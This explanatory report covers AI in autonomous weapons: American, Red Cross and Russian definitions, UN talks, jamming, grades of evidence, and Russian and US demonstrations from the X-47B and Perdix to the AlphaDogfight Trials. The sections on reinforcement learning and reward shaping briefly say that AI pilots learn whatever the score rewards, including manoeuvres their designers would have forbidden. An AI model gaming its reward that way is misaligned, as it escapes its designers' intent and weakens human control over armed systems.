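# AI in autonomous weapons: Russian and American demonstrations, and the risks of escalation and lost human control

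## What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. The idea is older than artificial intelligence (AI). Land mines fit this definition, as do ships' guns that fire on incoming missiles automatically. Software that can recognise vehicles in camera images or fly aircraft is much newer, and Russia and the United States have both put such software into drones and other aircraft. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some military drones leave every choice of target to a person, and that some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

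Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 the member states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). For most of that decade they could not agree on which weapons they were discussing. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning in the American debate either.

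### The steps of an attack

Most attacks on a distant target follow the same steps. A person or machine searches an area, detects an object that stands out from the background, and tracks it in case it moves. Target recognition then assigns the object to a class such as "truck" or "fuel tank". Target selection is the decision to attack this particular object. The last step is the strike, which for a guided weapon includes terminal guidance, the steering in the last part of the flight.

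Either a person or a machine can do each of these steps. The pilot of an ordinary remote-controlled drone does nearly all of them by eye, on a screen. Some more sophisticated drones can navigate, find vehicles and home in on one, while a person still chooses which to attack. A pressure mine has no computer, but it works without a person once soldiers have laid it. A weapon's autonomy therefore depends on whether a person or a machine does each step, especially selecting the target, and has little to do with how sophisticated the weapon is.

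Recognising an object is different from selecting it as a target. When software labels an object on a screen "truck", it has recognised the object, but a person still has to decide whether to attack it. If the weapon has a standing instruction to attack anything it recognises as a truck, recognising a truck also selects it as a target, and nobody has a chance to object in between.

### American, Red Cross and Russian definitions

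The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage [attack] targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version dropped the word "human", but also that its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning barely changed.

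Within that category, the directive defines a narrower one, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which is designed to let an operator stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Such a weapon is still autonomous because the operator does not select the targets.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and home in. A specific target group must be a discrete group, such as one particular formation of tanks, rather than a general class or a particular model of tank. An officer who orders an attack on the four tanks on a certain ridge has therefore selected the targets, while one who orders an attack on any tank of a given model in the valley has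 left the selection to the weapon.

Soldiers and journalists often describe these distinctions more loosely. A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, "on the loop" if they can watch and stop it, and "out of the loop" if they can do neither. Semi-autonomous weapons keep a human in the loop, and operator-supervised ones keep a human on it. American policy on this is changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that a revised targeting doctrine foresees AI that starts actions while humans monitor, and AP reported a presidential order to update the directive.

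The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses almost the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it attacks when information from its sensors (heat, movement, shape, weight, sound) matches a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike, which is the ICRC's central concern (ICRC, 2026). The technology can be crude or complex. Autonomy in other functions, such as navigation or locking on to a target that someone has already defined, does not make a weapon autonomous, and the definition also excludes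 computer tools that only advise a human. The ICRC also objects to saying that weapons make "decisions", since a human always decides to launch.

Russia defines the category differently. *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition* (2018) gives the Russian defence ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapon system, which includes remote-controlled uncrewed equipment but excludes munitions. In its 2024 submission to the UN, Russia dropped remote control and defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out its missions without any involvement of the operator.

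Two conditions in that sentence narrow the category. "Other than ordnance" appears to exclude every weapon that destroys itself in the attack, which would include loitering munitions, the expendable armed drones that can wait over an area before diving on a target. "Without any involvement" excludes any system in which an operator plays even a small part. This second condition also seems to conflict with the rest of the submission, in which Russia wants the control system to let a human operator change the weapon's mode or switch it off, and recommends that operators monitor such weapons continuously. Perhaps the drafters meant involvement in the mission and not oversight of it, but they don't explain.

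The disagreement is over whether functions should define the category. The Pentagon and the ICRC both define an autonomous weapon by whether it selects and attacks targets. Russia rejects a definition based on functions alone because, as it explained in a 2018 paper, such a definition would include the highly automated systems that armed forces already have. This is an argument from consequences, and a state that owns many such systems has an obvious interest in making it. The objection still has some merit, because a category that includes both a land mine and a drone with a trained image recogniser does not by itself show what is new about the drone. But Russia's approach leaves almost nothing in the category, and in the same paper Russia lamented "the lack of" any "actually operating" weapons of this kind.

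Disagreement over definitions can also delay regulation. The Russian Federation (2026) holds that discussing restrictions is premature until states share basic terminology, including a definition of AI. In a forum that works by consensus, a state can put off rules for as long as it refuses to accept a definition.

The expert group that works under the convention got further than this might suggest. In September 2025 its chair's draft described weapons that "select and engage" a target, and delegates argued over whether "identify" belonged beside those verbs, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts. By December the 

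 draft had all three: the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2025) provisionally agreed on a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. Each added verb narrows the category, because the weapon must do all of the listed things by itself. A state could then argue that its weapon falls outside because an analyst had identified the type of target beforehand. The draft partly blocks that move, since an operator who sets the parameters of the target does not thereby take the weapon out of the category.

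The group adopted its final, non-binding text by consensus in September 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, quoted in Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, thought states had diluted the text in the last hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said Russia and the United States had weakened it, but counted the description of autonomous weapons among its positive elements.

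### Five hard cases

| Weapon | Pentagon directive | ICRC | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Outside the directive's scope | Autonomous | Outside the category |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous if it locks on to a pre-defined target | Outside, as a munition |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Outside, as an existing automated system |
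| Drone that follows a target its operator marked | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside, as an operator takes part |
| Drone sent to find any object of a trained class | Autonomous | Autonomous | Probably outside |

Mines show that what counts as an autonomous weapon depends on a definition's exemptions as well as its wording. Read literally, the definition in the American directive covers mines, because a mine, once activated, attacks whoever steps on it. But the directive does not apply to mines. The ICRC considers them unsophisticated autonomous weapons and sees the harm they did to civilians as a warning about other autonomous weapons.

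Some homing missiles are hard to classify because they lock on only after launch. The seeker switches on near the target area and homes in on what it finds there. The Pentagon's directive still counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets lie within the seeker's view. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile. The same missile would be difficult to call semi-autonomous if a crew fired it into a crowded shipping lane based on old information.

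Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on warships. In its automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and opens fire, though the crew can stop it. It is autonomous under the directive but needs no special approval from senior officials, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. The ICRC finds that most autonomous weapons now in use are similarly limited to military objects and to areas away from civilians, with an operator watching in real time. Such supervision can fail, as it did when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

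The drone that follows a marked target is not autonomous under any of the three definitions. Its tracking software may lose the marked truck behind a tree and start following a similar one that nobody selected. But because the directive's definition of semi-autonomous covers weapons *intended* to attack only selected targets, the switch counts as a failure and the drone remains semi-autonomous.

The last case matters most for current drones, and Ukraine's military intelligence says that Russia's V2U works this way. A person chooses the area, the class of object and the time of launch, and the weapon chooses the object. The Pentagon does not count a class as a specific target group, and the ICRC counts a trained class as a target profile, so the weapon is autonomous under both definitions. According to a UN transcript, the chair read the UN text the same way in the expert group's final session,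 saying that a system that itself determines which objects within a class to attack is not excluded merely because a human set the class. Russia's definition seems to exclude the drone, certainly if it is expendable. Russia's 2018 paper opposed any discussion of drones as autonomous weapons, which would rule out discussing reusable ones too.

### Written rules and machine learning

Phalanx and the drone with a trained class are both autonomous, but their target profiles are made differently. For an older air-defence weapon, engineers write the rules themselves, such as firing if an object is approaching, faster than a certain speed and within a certain distance. Anyone who has the rules can work out what will trigger the weapon. Errors come mostly from situations the engineers did not foresee, such as a friendly aircraft on the wrong course. With machine learning, engineers supply examples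 and a procedure for adjusting the software to fit them. The resulting conditions are spread across a very large number of numerical settings that nobody can read as a rule, so engineers have to find the errors by testing. They use machine learning anyway because nobody has managed to write good rules for recognising a truck in a camera image when a net covers half of it.

An image recogniser learns from thousands of pictures that people have labelled with what each one shows. It is a network of adjustable numbers, or weights, that turns the pixels of an image into a probability for each class on a fixed list. For each picture, a training program computes a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The program then shifts each weight slightly in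 the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Engineers measure the error rate on images that they kept out of training. That rate holds only for similar images, and it can be much higher when there is snow, smoke or camouflage. A simple recogniser also has to divide all its probability among the classes on its list, so if there is no class for ambulances, it may label an ambulance as a truck with high confidence.

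Labelled examples are of little use for teaching software to fly, since nobody can mark the right movement of the controls for every instant of a fight. Designers instead usually train AI pilots, the software that controls an aircraft's flight path, by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. They build a simulator and a scoring rule, which might give points for a good position behind the opponent and deduct many for hitting the ground. At each moment the software receives the state of the simulated aircraft, takes an action and gets a reward *r*. Training aims to maximise the total, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + ..., where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count a little less. The first flights are close to random. After each batch, the training program makes the actions that led to better totals more likely. The software becomes good at whatever the score rewards,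 which may include manoeuvres that the designers would have forbidden had they thought of them, and its skill may not carry over fully from the simulator to a real aircraft. An AI pilot does not by itself make an aircraft an autonomous weapon, because a human on board may still select every target.

### Why jamming favours onboard decisions

A remotely flown drone usually depends on radio for satellite navigation and for the link that carries video to the operator and commands back. Jamming overwhelms these signals with stronger noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken quickly with distance, so a jammer next to the target can overpower the signal of an operator many kilometres away, and the drone tends to lose its link as it nears the target, when the operator needs it most. Spoofing feeds the receiver false signals. The directive lists both jamming and spoofing among the causes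 of failure in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes how Russian forces fly drones by fibre-optic cable instead of radio, which keeps the operator in full control under heavy jamming. The article also reports that Russian crews have used these drones to hunt civilians, so having a human in the loop does not guarantee that an attack is lawful. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

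The other answer is to move steps of the attack on board, and how many depends on when the link fails. If it holds until the operator has seen and marked the target, the drone only needs terminal guidance for the last stretch, and a human still selects the target. If it fails earlier, the drone arrives with nobody watching and can either break off the attack or select a target itself. The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon that cannot stay within its operator's intentions to end the engagement or seek further input, but jamming may make the operator unreachable. A commander who loses many drones this way has a strong reason to want target selection on board too. Russia faces that pressure daily in Ukraine, and the United States faces it in planning for enemies who can jam. The directive already requires tests against opponents who take countermeasures. Jamming can also end human supervision,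 because a human on the loop cannot intervene once the link is dead, even if the weapon is still officially classed as supervised.

It is hard to establish how autonomous either country's weapons have become. The Lieber Institute article says that humans still make the final decision to attack with Russia's AI-assisted drones, but some Ukrainian accounts suggest otherwise.

### Four grades of evidence

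Claims about these weapons differ greatly in what stands behind them, and it helps to sort them into four grades.

The weakest kind of evidence is an announcement by a ministry or manufacturer that a weapon can do something, or that the army will buy it. Announcements are good evidence of intentions and of very little else. An army's own account of its success in combat also belongs in this category until someone else confirms it.

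A staged display, such as a parade, a trade fair or a live demonstration before officials or cameras, is somewhat better evidence. It shows that the hardware exists and perhaps that it worked once. But the organisers choose the targets, the weather and the camera angle, and a hidden operator can do much of what the audience attributes to the software.

In an instrumented test, engineers set the conditions beforehand and record what the system does, including its failures. The test is more useful if people other than the manufacturer can examine the data. Even a good test covers only the conditions the testers tried, and an enemy will look for conditions they did not try.

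The fourth grade is combat use that wreckage or independent observers confirm. It is the best evidence that a weapon works outside a test range, but it may not show whether the weapon acted autonomously. Investigators can recover a camera, a processor and sometimes the software from a crashed drone, which shows what the drone could do. But many of these weapons have several modes, and the wreck may not show whether a person approved that particular strike. Anews makes the same point about public information on individual attacks. The evidence that a drone works as a weapon can therefore reach the fourth grade while the evidence of its autonomy remains at the first.

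## Early demonstrations in Russia and the United States, to 2020

In the 2010s, Russia and the United States demonstrated autonomous machines on camera. Most performed tasks much narrower than fighting on their own, which journalists often suggested they would soon do. The American machines landed on a ship, refueled, flew in a group or sailed. Russia showed two ground robots and a gun turret that its maker said could pick out targets.

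### The X-47B

Northrop Grumman built the X-47B, a tailless jet about the size of a fighter, so the US Navy could test whether an uncrewed aircraft could operate from an aircraft carrier. Carrier landings are hard because the runway is short and moving, and the aircraft must touch down where its hook will catch one of the steel cables stretched across the deck. The X-47B made such a landing, known as an arrested landing, aboard USS George H.W. Bush on 10 July 2013. In *Unmanned X-47B makes historic landing aboard USS George H.W. Bush*, NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, called it the first arrested landing by an unmanned aircraft on a modern carrier. The team had already practised at an airfield ashore and launched the aircraft from the same ship in May, according to NAVAIR's *U.S. Navy invites media to discuss historic X-47B landing*. In August 2014 the jet returned to sea to share a deck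 and a landing pattern with crewed aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *X-47B*.

The last task was refuelling in the air. A tanker trails a hose with a basket at the end, and the receiving aircraft pushes a fixed probe into the basket. On 22 April 2015 the X-47B exchanged messages with the tanker, steered its own probe into the basket, took on more than 4,000 pounds of fuel (about 1,800 kilograms) and disconnected, according to AIN's *X-47B Accomplishes First Unmanned Aerial Refueling Mission* (2015). NAVAIR's *Fueled in flight* called this the first time any unmanned aircraft had refuelled in the air, but the safer claim is the narrower one in NAVAIR's *U.S. Navy invites media to discuss first ever X-47B autonomous aerial refueling*, that it was the first to do so by the probe-and-basket method.

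The software continuously worked out how to move the aircraft's controls to reach a point that people had chosen, but it did not choose missions. Electronic Design's *Autonomous Aerial Refueling Highlights Command-Control of Unmanned Aircraft* explains that the X-47B flew on pre-programmed instructions, and that neither of the two aircraft carried weapons or tested sensors. None of these flights involved finding or attacking a target, although the programme was officially named Unmanned Combat Air System.

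The X-47B tests are good evidence of autonomous flight and reach the third grade, the instrumented test. The Navy repeated the hard parts, including five contacts with the refuelling basket, although it also announced the results itself. The refuelling completed the programme's final objective, and the X-47B never entered service. The next drone the Navy ordered for its carriers, the MQ-25, is a tanker.

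### Perdix and the idea of a swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that divide tasks and adjust to one another without a human directing each one. The Pentagon's best-known early swarm used Perdix, a 290-gram drone with a body about 16 centimetres long. Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed it, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began adapting it for military use in 2013. On 26 October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters ejected a swarm of them over China Lake, California, from dispensers that normally release flares.

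A group can fly together without anyone planning its movement as a whole. Craig Reynolds, a computer animator, showed this in 1987 with simulated birds that followed three rules: steer away from neighbours that are too close, match the average speed and direction of those nearby, and move towards their centre. Each bird used information only about the birds around it. If a bird at the edge turned left, the average direction around it shifted slightly left, so its neighbours turned too, and the turn spread through the flock. The flock could also split around an obstacle and rejoin.

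Drones also need a rule for dividing up work. Suppose eight drones have to search a road. Each one broadcasts its position and the stretch it claims. If two claim the same stretch, the one further away gives it up and claims another. After a few rounds of messages, the claims no longer clash. This method is quick, though it may not find the best possible division. If a drone is lost and stops broadcasting, its claim lapses and a neighbour takes over the stretch, which engineers call self-healing.

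These are textbook rules, and Perdix's own may differ, but its developers described something similar. William Roper ran the Strategic Capabilities Office, the Pentagon unit in charge of the tests. He explained in CBS News' *The Coming Swarm* that his team told the drones to fly down a road together and they divided the work among themselves. The drones reported their positions and actions to one another many times a second, according to Stars and Stripes' *Pentagon unveils Perdix micro-drone swarm*. Unlike Reynolds's birds, every Perdix communicated with all the others, not only with its neighbours. That left no leader for an enemy to shoot down, but it also made the swarm dependent on radio between the drones. An enemy could try to jam that radio, though nobody is known to have tried at China Lake.

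People still chose the swarm's task. The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* compares the operators to a sports coach who calls "plays", such as watching over a field. The drones worked out how to carry out a play but could not change the play itself. This comparison is more useful than Roper's description of the drones, in the Department of Defense press release, as "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain".

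Roper described the results most fully in Air Force Magazine's *Perdix Program Could be DOD’s Pathfinder to Progressive Projects*. His engineers removed individual drones from the group in flight to test whether the others would detect the loss and reorganise, then tested whether the removed drones could rejoin the group. A signal shut down any drone that failed to respond within 60 seconds. At the test site, the team wrote the software for the final manoeuvre within hours. Eight months later Roper said everything "appeared to work according to plan", though the team was still going through the data.

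Accounts of the demonstration differ. The Pentagon's figure is 103 drones, while a voice in the CBS film counts 104. Roper said that more than 90 per cent survived the ejection, so it is unclear whether the jets released 103 or whether 103 were still flying afterwards. CBS viewers heard that the fighters were travelling at almost the speed of sound, but the official figure is Mach 0.6, or six-tenths of it. The War Zone's *60 Minutes Does an Infomercial On Drone Swarms For The Pentagon* complained about the tone of the broadcast, with some justice. But the demonstration was also a test, in which the engineers disturbed the swarm on purpose and recorded what it did. That puts the coordination at the third grade, though only the people who built the system reported on the data.

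Perdix carried no weapons, so the swarm had no attack to decide on, and its success is not evidence about target selection. Roper said after the test that his office could now "start thinking about payloads". The obvious one was a camera for surveillance, and CBS also mentioned decoys and radar jammers.

The Pentagon planned to have companies build Perdix in batches of up to 1,000, and Defense Daily's *DoD Office Amassing Flight Tests Of Expendable Micro UAV* reported that Roper would decide whether it was ready for the Air Force. The project was still in development in February 2018. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Advanced Innovative Technologies* (2018) requested $10.9 million for the following fiscal year, for a seventh generation with longer endurance and more processing power. No American service seems to have put Perdix into regular use since.

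### Sea Hunter

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed Sea Hunter, an unarmed, uncrewed ship with three hulls, to follow diesel-powered submarines by sonar for weeks at a time. Its programme manager, Scott Littlefield, told 60 Minutes' *Military Drones* that the Navy could buy 50 to 100 of them for the price of one warship.

When the CBS crew went aboard, the ship had been operating autonomously for only a few weeks and still carried a crew in case something went wrong. Its software could not yet follow the rules for avoiding collisions at sea. Those rules are hard to program because they not only specify which vessel gives way but also require good seamanship, so the software has to identify the type of ship approaching and predict what its captain is likely to do. CBS put a Pacific crossing without a crew at least two years away.

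CBS filmed a display during an early sea trial of Sea Hunter, which is evidence of the second grade that the ship could steer itself for a while under supervision. Its use for hunting submarines was still only planned. Leidos, the company that built the ship, announced in early 2019 that it had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back almost entirely without people aboard. The Navy later used it in exercises as an experimental vessel.

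### Kalashnikov's gun module

In July 2017, Kalashnikov, the Russian maker of the AK rifles, seemed to claim that one of its weapons could choose what to shoot, a claim not made for any of the American programmes above. Its communications director, Sofiya Ivanova, said the company had developed a "fully automated combat module" with a neural network that could identify targets and make decisions, according to TASS's *Kalashnikov gunmaker develops combat module based on artificial intelligence*. A combat module is a gun on a powered mount that can sit on a vehicle. According to Defense One's *Russian Weapons Maker To Build AI-Directed Guns* (2017), a console in Kalashnikov's module continually processed images and directed the gun.

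If "decisions" included opening fire, the module would be an autonomous weapon under the American and Red Cross definitions. It might even meet Russia's, since a turret is not a munition. But the company never said clearly whether they did. Its deputy director, Vladimir Dmitriev, said that once the network had recognised a potential target it could "make a decision on how to act". The Truth About Guns, an American firearms site, took this to mean that the system would find and shoot people by itself. The decision could equally be to keep the camera on the object and alert an operator.

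Kalashnikov released a video of the turret at the Army-2017 trade show that August and said that it could work either independently or under remote control, so a hidden operator may have been controlling it in the video. Defense Mirror's *Kalashnikov To Begin Production Of Combat Module Using Neural Network Technologies* (2017) reported that the company's director, Alexei Krivoruchko, said that it could not "demonstrate openly everything" but that the technology was in successful use. He did not say how often the turret mistook civilians for soldiers. According to VICE's *How Worried Should You Be About the AK-47 Company’s New Killer Robots*, the AI would probably not be much use in combat even if it was real.

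The turret was displayed, so it reaches the second grade, but its ability to select targets stays at the first. Production was supposed to begin by the following year, but the Russian army seems never to have adopted the module. Russia's 2018 complaint about the lack of such weapons also weakens the claim.

### Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is a ground robot the size of a small tank, with a 30-millimetre cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles. Its designers meant an operator to drive and fire it from up to three kilometres away. The Russian military tried it out in Syria, and the results became public because a Russian defence ministry researcher, Andrei Anisimov, presented them at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* give the same main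 figures:

| | Reported result in Syria |
|---|---|
| Control range among low-rise buildings | 300–500 metres on average |
| Short losses of control (up to one minute) | 17 |
| Long losses of control (up to an hour and a half) | 2 |
| Range at which the sensors could identify targets | 2 kilometres at most |
| Cannon | 6 delays and 1 failure |

So the operators had to stay within roughly a tenth to a sixth of the intended distance, which defeats much of the purpose of a robot meant to keep soldiers away from the fighting. The robot could fire only when standing still, because its gun and sights were not stabilised. One of its optical instruments repeatedly detected objects that were not there. An English version of the report on an unsigned blog, btvtinfo (2019), also lists eight faults in launching missiles, and black-and-white, low-resolution screens for the crew. The blog is a weaker source,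 but these details are consistent with the rest of the report.

Artificial intelligence did not cause these failures, since people drove and aimed the Uran-9. Anisimov listed a low level of autonomy among the general problems of such robots. The published accounts do not mention enemy jamming, so buildings and poor equipment may have been enough to break the link. The robot stood in a street for an hour and a half without contact with its operator, which is a good reason to give such machines some ability to act alone. Anisimov recommended more autonomous navigation and more secure communications. He expected that combat robots would not be effective in ordinary fighting for another 10 to 15 years, and thought they were best suited to single attacks on fixed, defended positions.

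This evidence is hard to assign a single grade because the robot was used in a real war, but the account comes from the military that used it, and no outside observer confirmed the figures. Bendett cautions "if true". Still, an army's report of its own failures deserves more trust than a report of its successes, because it has less reason to invent failures. The numbers are also specific enough to suggest that somebody kept a log.

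The Russian army still went ahead with the Uran-9. Task &amp; Purpose reported the planned adoption within months of the conference, and the robot entered service in 2019, according to UNITED24 Media's *From Hype to Humiliation*. That outlet is Ukrainian and hardly neutral. Its later account describes a robot that kept breaking down despite Russian claims of series production. It also says the vehicle has some limited ability to engage targets without manual control, though nothing reported from Syria shows it doing so.

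### Marker

Marker, a tracked robot that can carry machine guns, anti-tank missiles and small drones, was built for experiments. A Russian state research fund that resembles DARPA began the project in 2018 with the company Android Technics. Popular Science's *Russia's Marker robot is a testbed for its next-gen military tech* describes a 2019 demonstration in which the robot's turret followed the movements of an infantryman's rifle scope. The robot's gun turned towards whatever the soldier aimed at, so the soldier was selecting the target. Marker also moved in formation with 15 small drones, which showed some coordination, but it is unclear how much of the formation was scripted.

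Marker's most substantial public work was a security patrol at Vostochny, a Russian spaceport. The fund said that the robot used machine vision to follow a designated route and found its own way around obstacles, according to Defense Mirror's *Russia’s Marker Robot Patrols Vostochny Spaceport*. The software could choose a path around a parked vehicle, for example, but people decided where the robot patrolled. The claim is believable, but it comes from the developer, and patrolling a guarded site is much easier than driving across a battlefield under fire.

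Defence Blog reported that the fund planned to finish testing in 2021 and then hand the Marker robot to the defence ministry. Android Technics later said that its work was complete. In early 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, announced that Markers were going to the front in Ukraine and would automatically recognise American and German tanks. No independent source seems to have confirmed that a Marker ever selected a target there.

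### How the two records compare

Defense One wrote in 2017 that Russia and the United States were on "wildly different paths to autonomy". The American demonstrations generally tested flight and coordination without weapons. The X-47B, Perdix and Sea Hunter were all unarmed, and software did not select anything to attack in any of their demonstrations. It is less clear that the Russians boasted about target selection without testing it.

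The one exception appeared in the same CBS programme as Perdix and Sea Hunter. At the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, an aerial robot and a ground robot searched a mock village for the reporter David Martin. Engineers had loaded about 50,000 pictures of him the night before. The robots recognised him, sent his position to a missile boat on the Potomac River and aimed the boat's weapon. A naval officer supervised and would have had to give permission to fire, but nobody fired during the demonstration.

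This went further towards an attack than anything the Russian developers are known to have shown in public by then. It was still semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's sense, because people had selected the one man the robots were looking for and a human was in the loop for the shot. One of the engineers said that the system's scores gave about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. That seems to be the software's own confidence in a single match, not an error rate measured on many people, including some who look like the target. A successful search for one cooperative reporter can't establish that rate.

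The comparison is weaker on the Russian side because, before 2020, it fits only the Kalashnikov module. The Uran-9 was tested in an actual war, a harder trial than any of the American machines had, and a Russian official made the poor results public. Marker's developers mostly claimed navigation and coordination, much as the Americans did. Bendett also thought that Russian manufacturers were similar to American ones in promoting their products before they were proven.

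By 2020 there was reasonably strong public evidence that software could fly, steer and coordinate machines, but almost none from either Russia or the United States that it could be trusted to choose a target. It is fairly easy to tell whether an aircraft has landed or a drone has kept its place in a group, and testers can repeat the test until it works. To test target selection properly, they would have to show the software a realistic mixture of soldiers, civilians, vehicles and decoys, in bad light and against an enemy trying to fool it, and count the mistakes. Neither country published such a test for any of these machines.

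Newer projects were already drawing attention away from these machines. Russia had flown the Okhotnik, a large uncrewed combat jet, and shown the Lancet loitering munition. In the United States, an AI pilot had beaten a human pilot in DARPA's simulated AlphaDogfight contest.

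## AI pilots in fighter aircraft

In August 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced American F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. Three years later, AI pilots flew a real F-16 in mock fights against an F-16 flown by a human, and officials have not said who won. Both contests were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme DARPA began in 2019 to develop air-combat software that pilots would trust.

ACE tested its software in dogfights, close-range fights in which each aircraft manoeuvres to aim its gun at the other. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office in charge of ACE, called the dogfight "a closed-world problem" that an algorithm can learn well, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. Engineers understand the physics, the fight lasts a few minutes, and one side usually wins. People assigned the opponent before each fight, so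 ACE tested how well software could fly and aim, but not how it would select targets.

### How an AI pilot learns to dogfight

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes how Lockheed Martin trained the AI pilot that finished second in the 2020 contest. Fifty times per simulated second, the software received the state of its own aircraft, including its position, speed, orientation, fuel and thrust. It also received the opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and remaining "health". It then adjusted the ailerons, which roll the aircraft; the elevator, which pitches the nose up or down; the rudder, which swings the nose sideways; and the throttle.

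The simulated gun did damage automatically, without bullets or a trigger, whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone projecting from the aircraft's nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres). The damage per second was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, where *d* is the distance in feet, so it fell from 1 at 500 feet to 0.4 at 2,000 feet and zero at 3,000. Pope and colleagues give the cone's angle as 2 degrees and Aviation Week gives 1 degree, but both probably mean the same cone, which reached 1 degree to either side of the nose. At 2,000 feet, the cone was only about 70 feet across, not much more than the length of an F-16.

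Training is hard to start if the software earns points only for damage. Untrained software moves the controls at random and will almost never point such a narrow cone at another jet, so it gets no points and learns nothing. Lockheed's engineers therefore added points for intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping. The AI pilot gained points for pointing its nose closer to the opponent, for getting behind it and for closing in from there. It lost points when it entered the opponent's cone and when it flew close to 1,000 feet, the altitude below which an aircraft lost the fight.

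DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that reward shaping often encourages behaviour the designers did not intend, and can keep the software from finding the best tactics because the designers have already specified part of the answer. They worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator and ran the contest for DARPA. For their own AI pilots, they relied on a curriculum that starts with easier tasks and gradually builds up to the full fight.

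Lockheed divided the job among several neural networks. One learned to hold a position behind the opponent that the opponent could not escape. Two others specialised in shooting. The aggressive one took the most damaging shots at the risk of a counter-attack, while the conservative one tried to stay in a scoring position even if each hit did little damage. A separate network selected which of the three should fly, ten times a second. In evaluation, this combination won at least as often against each opponent as the best of the three did alone.

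An AI pilot that practises against only one opponent may learn tricks that fail against others. Lockheed started with simple scripted opponents and added harder ones once its AI pilot was winning more than half its fights. It eventually used 30 opponents, as well as copies of the AI pilot. The training program picked difficult opponents more often but still used the easy ones. APL used a similar method, self-play, in which the newest version of an AI pilot fights saved copies of older versions. When the newest version wins often enough, the program adds a copy of it to the opponents, so they get stronger as training continues.

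Heron Systems, the small company that won the contest, trained its AI pilot, Falco, against 102 other AI pilots with different scores and different ways of controlling the aircraft. Aviation Week reports that the training took about five weeks and billions of dogfights, and gave Falco the equivalent of 30 years' flying experience. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because 30 years is less than a billion seconds and each dogfight would have lasted less than a second. The "4 billion training examples" that Heron mentioned were probably single moments within fights.

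### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA chose eight teams for its AlphaDogfight Trials: Heron, Lockheed Martin, Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The smallest was a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). At the first trial, in November 2019, the AI pilots struggled to fly at all. By January 2020, some of their manoeuvres looked familiar to fighter pilots. In the final event, on 18–20 August 2020, Heron beat Lockheed by 16 kills to 4 and earned a match against a human pilot.

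Falco's opponent, known only by his call sign, Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He flew with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls. Falco won all five fights. It made 15 valid gun attacks and Banger made none, according to The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*. Lockheed's AI pilot also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0.

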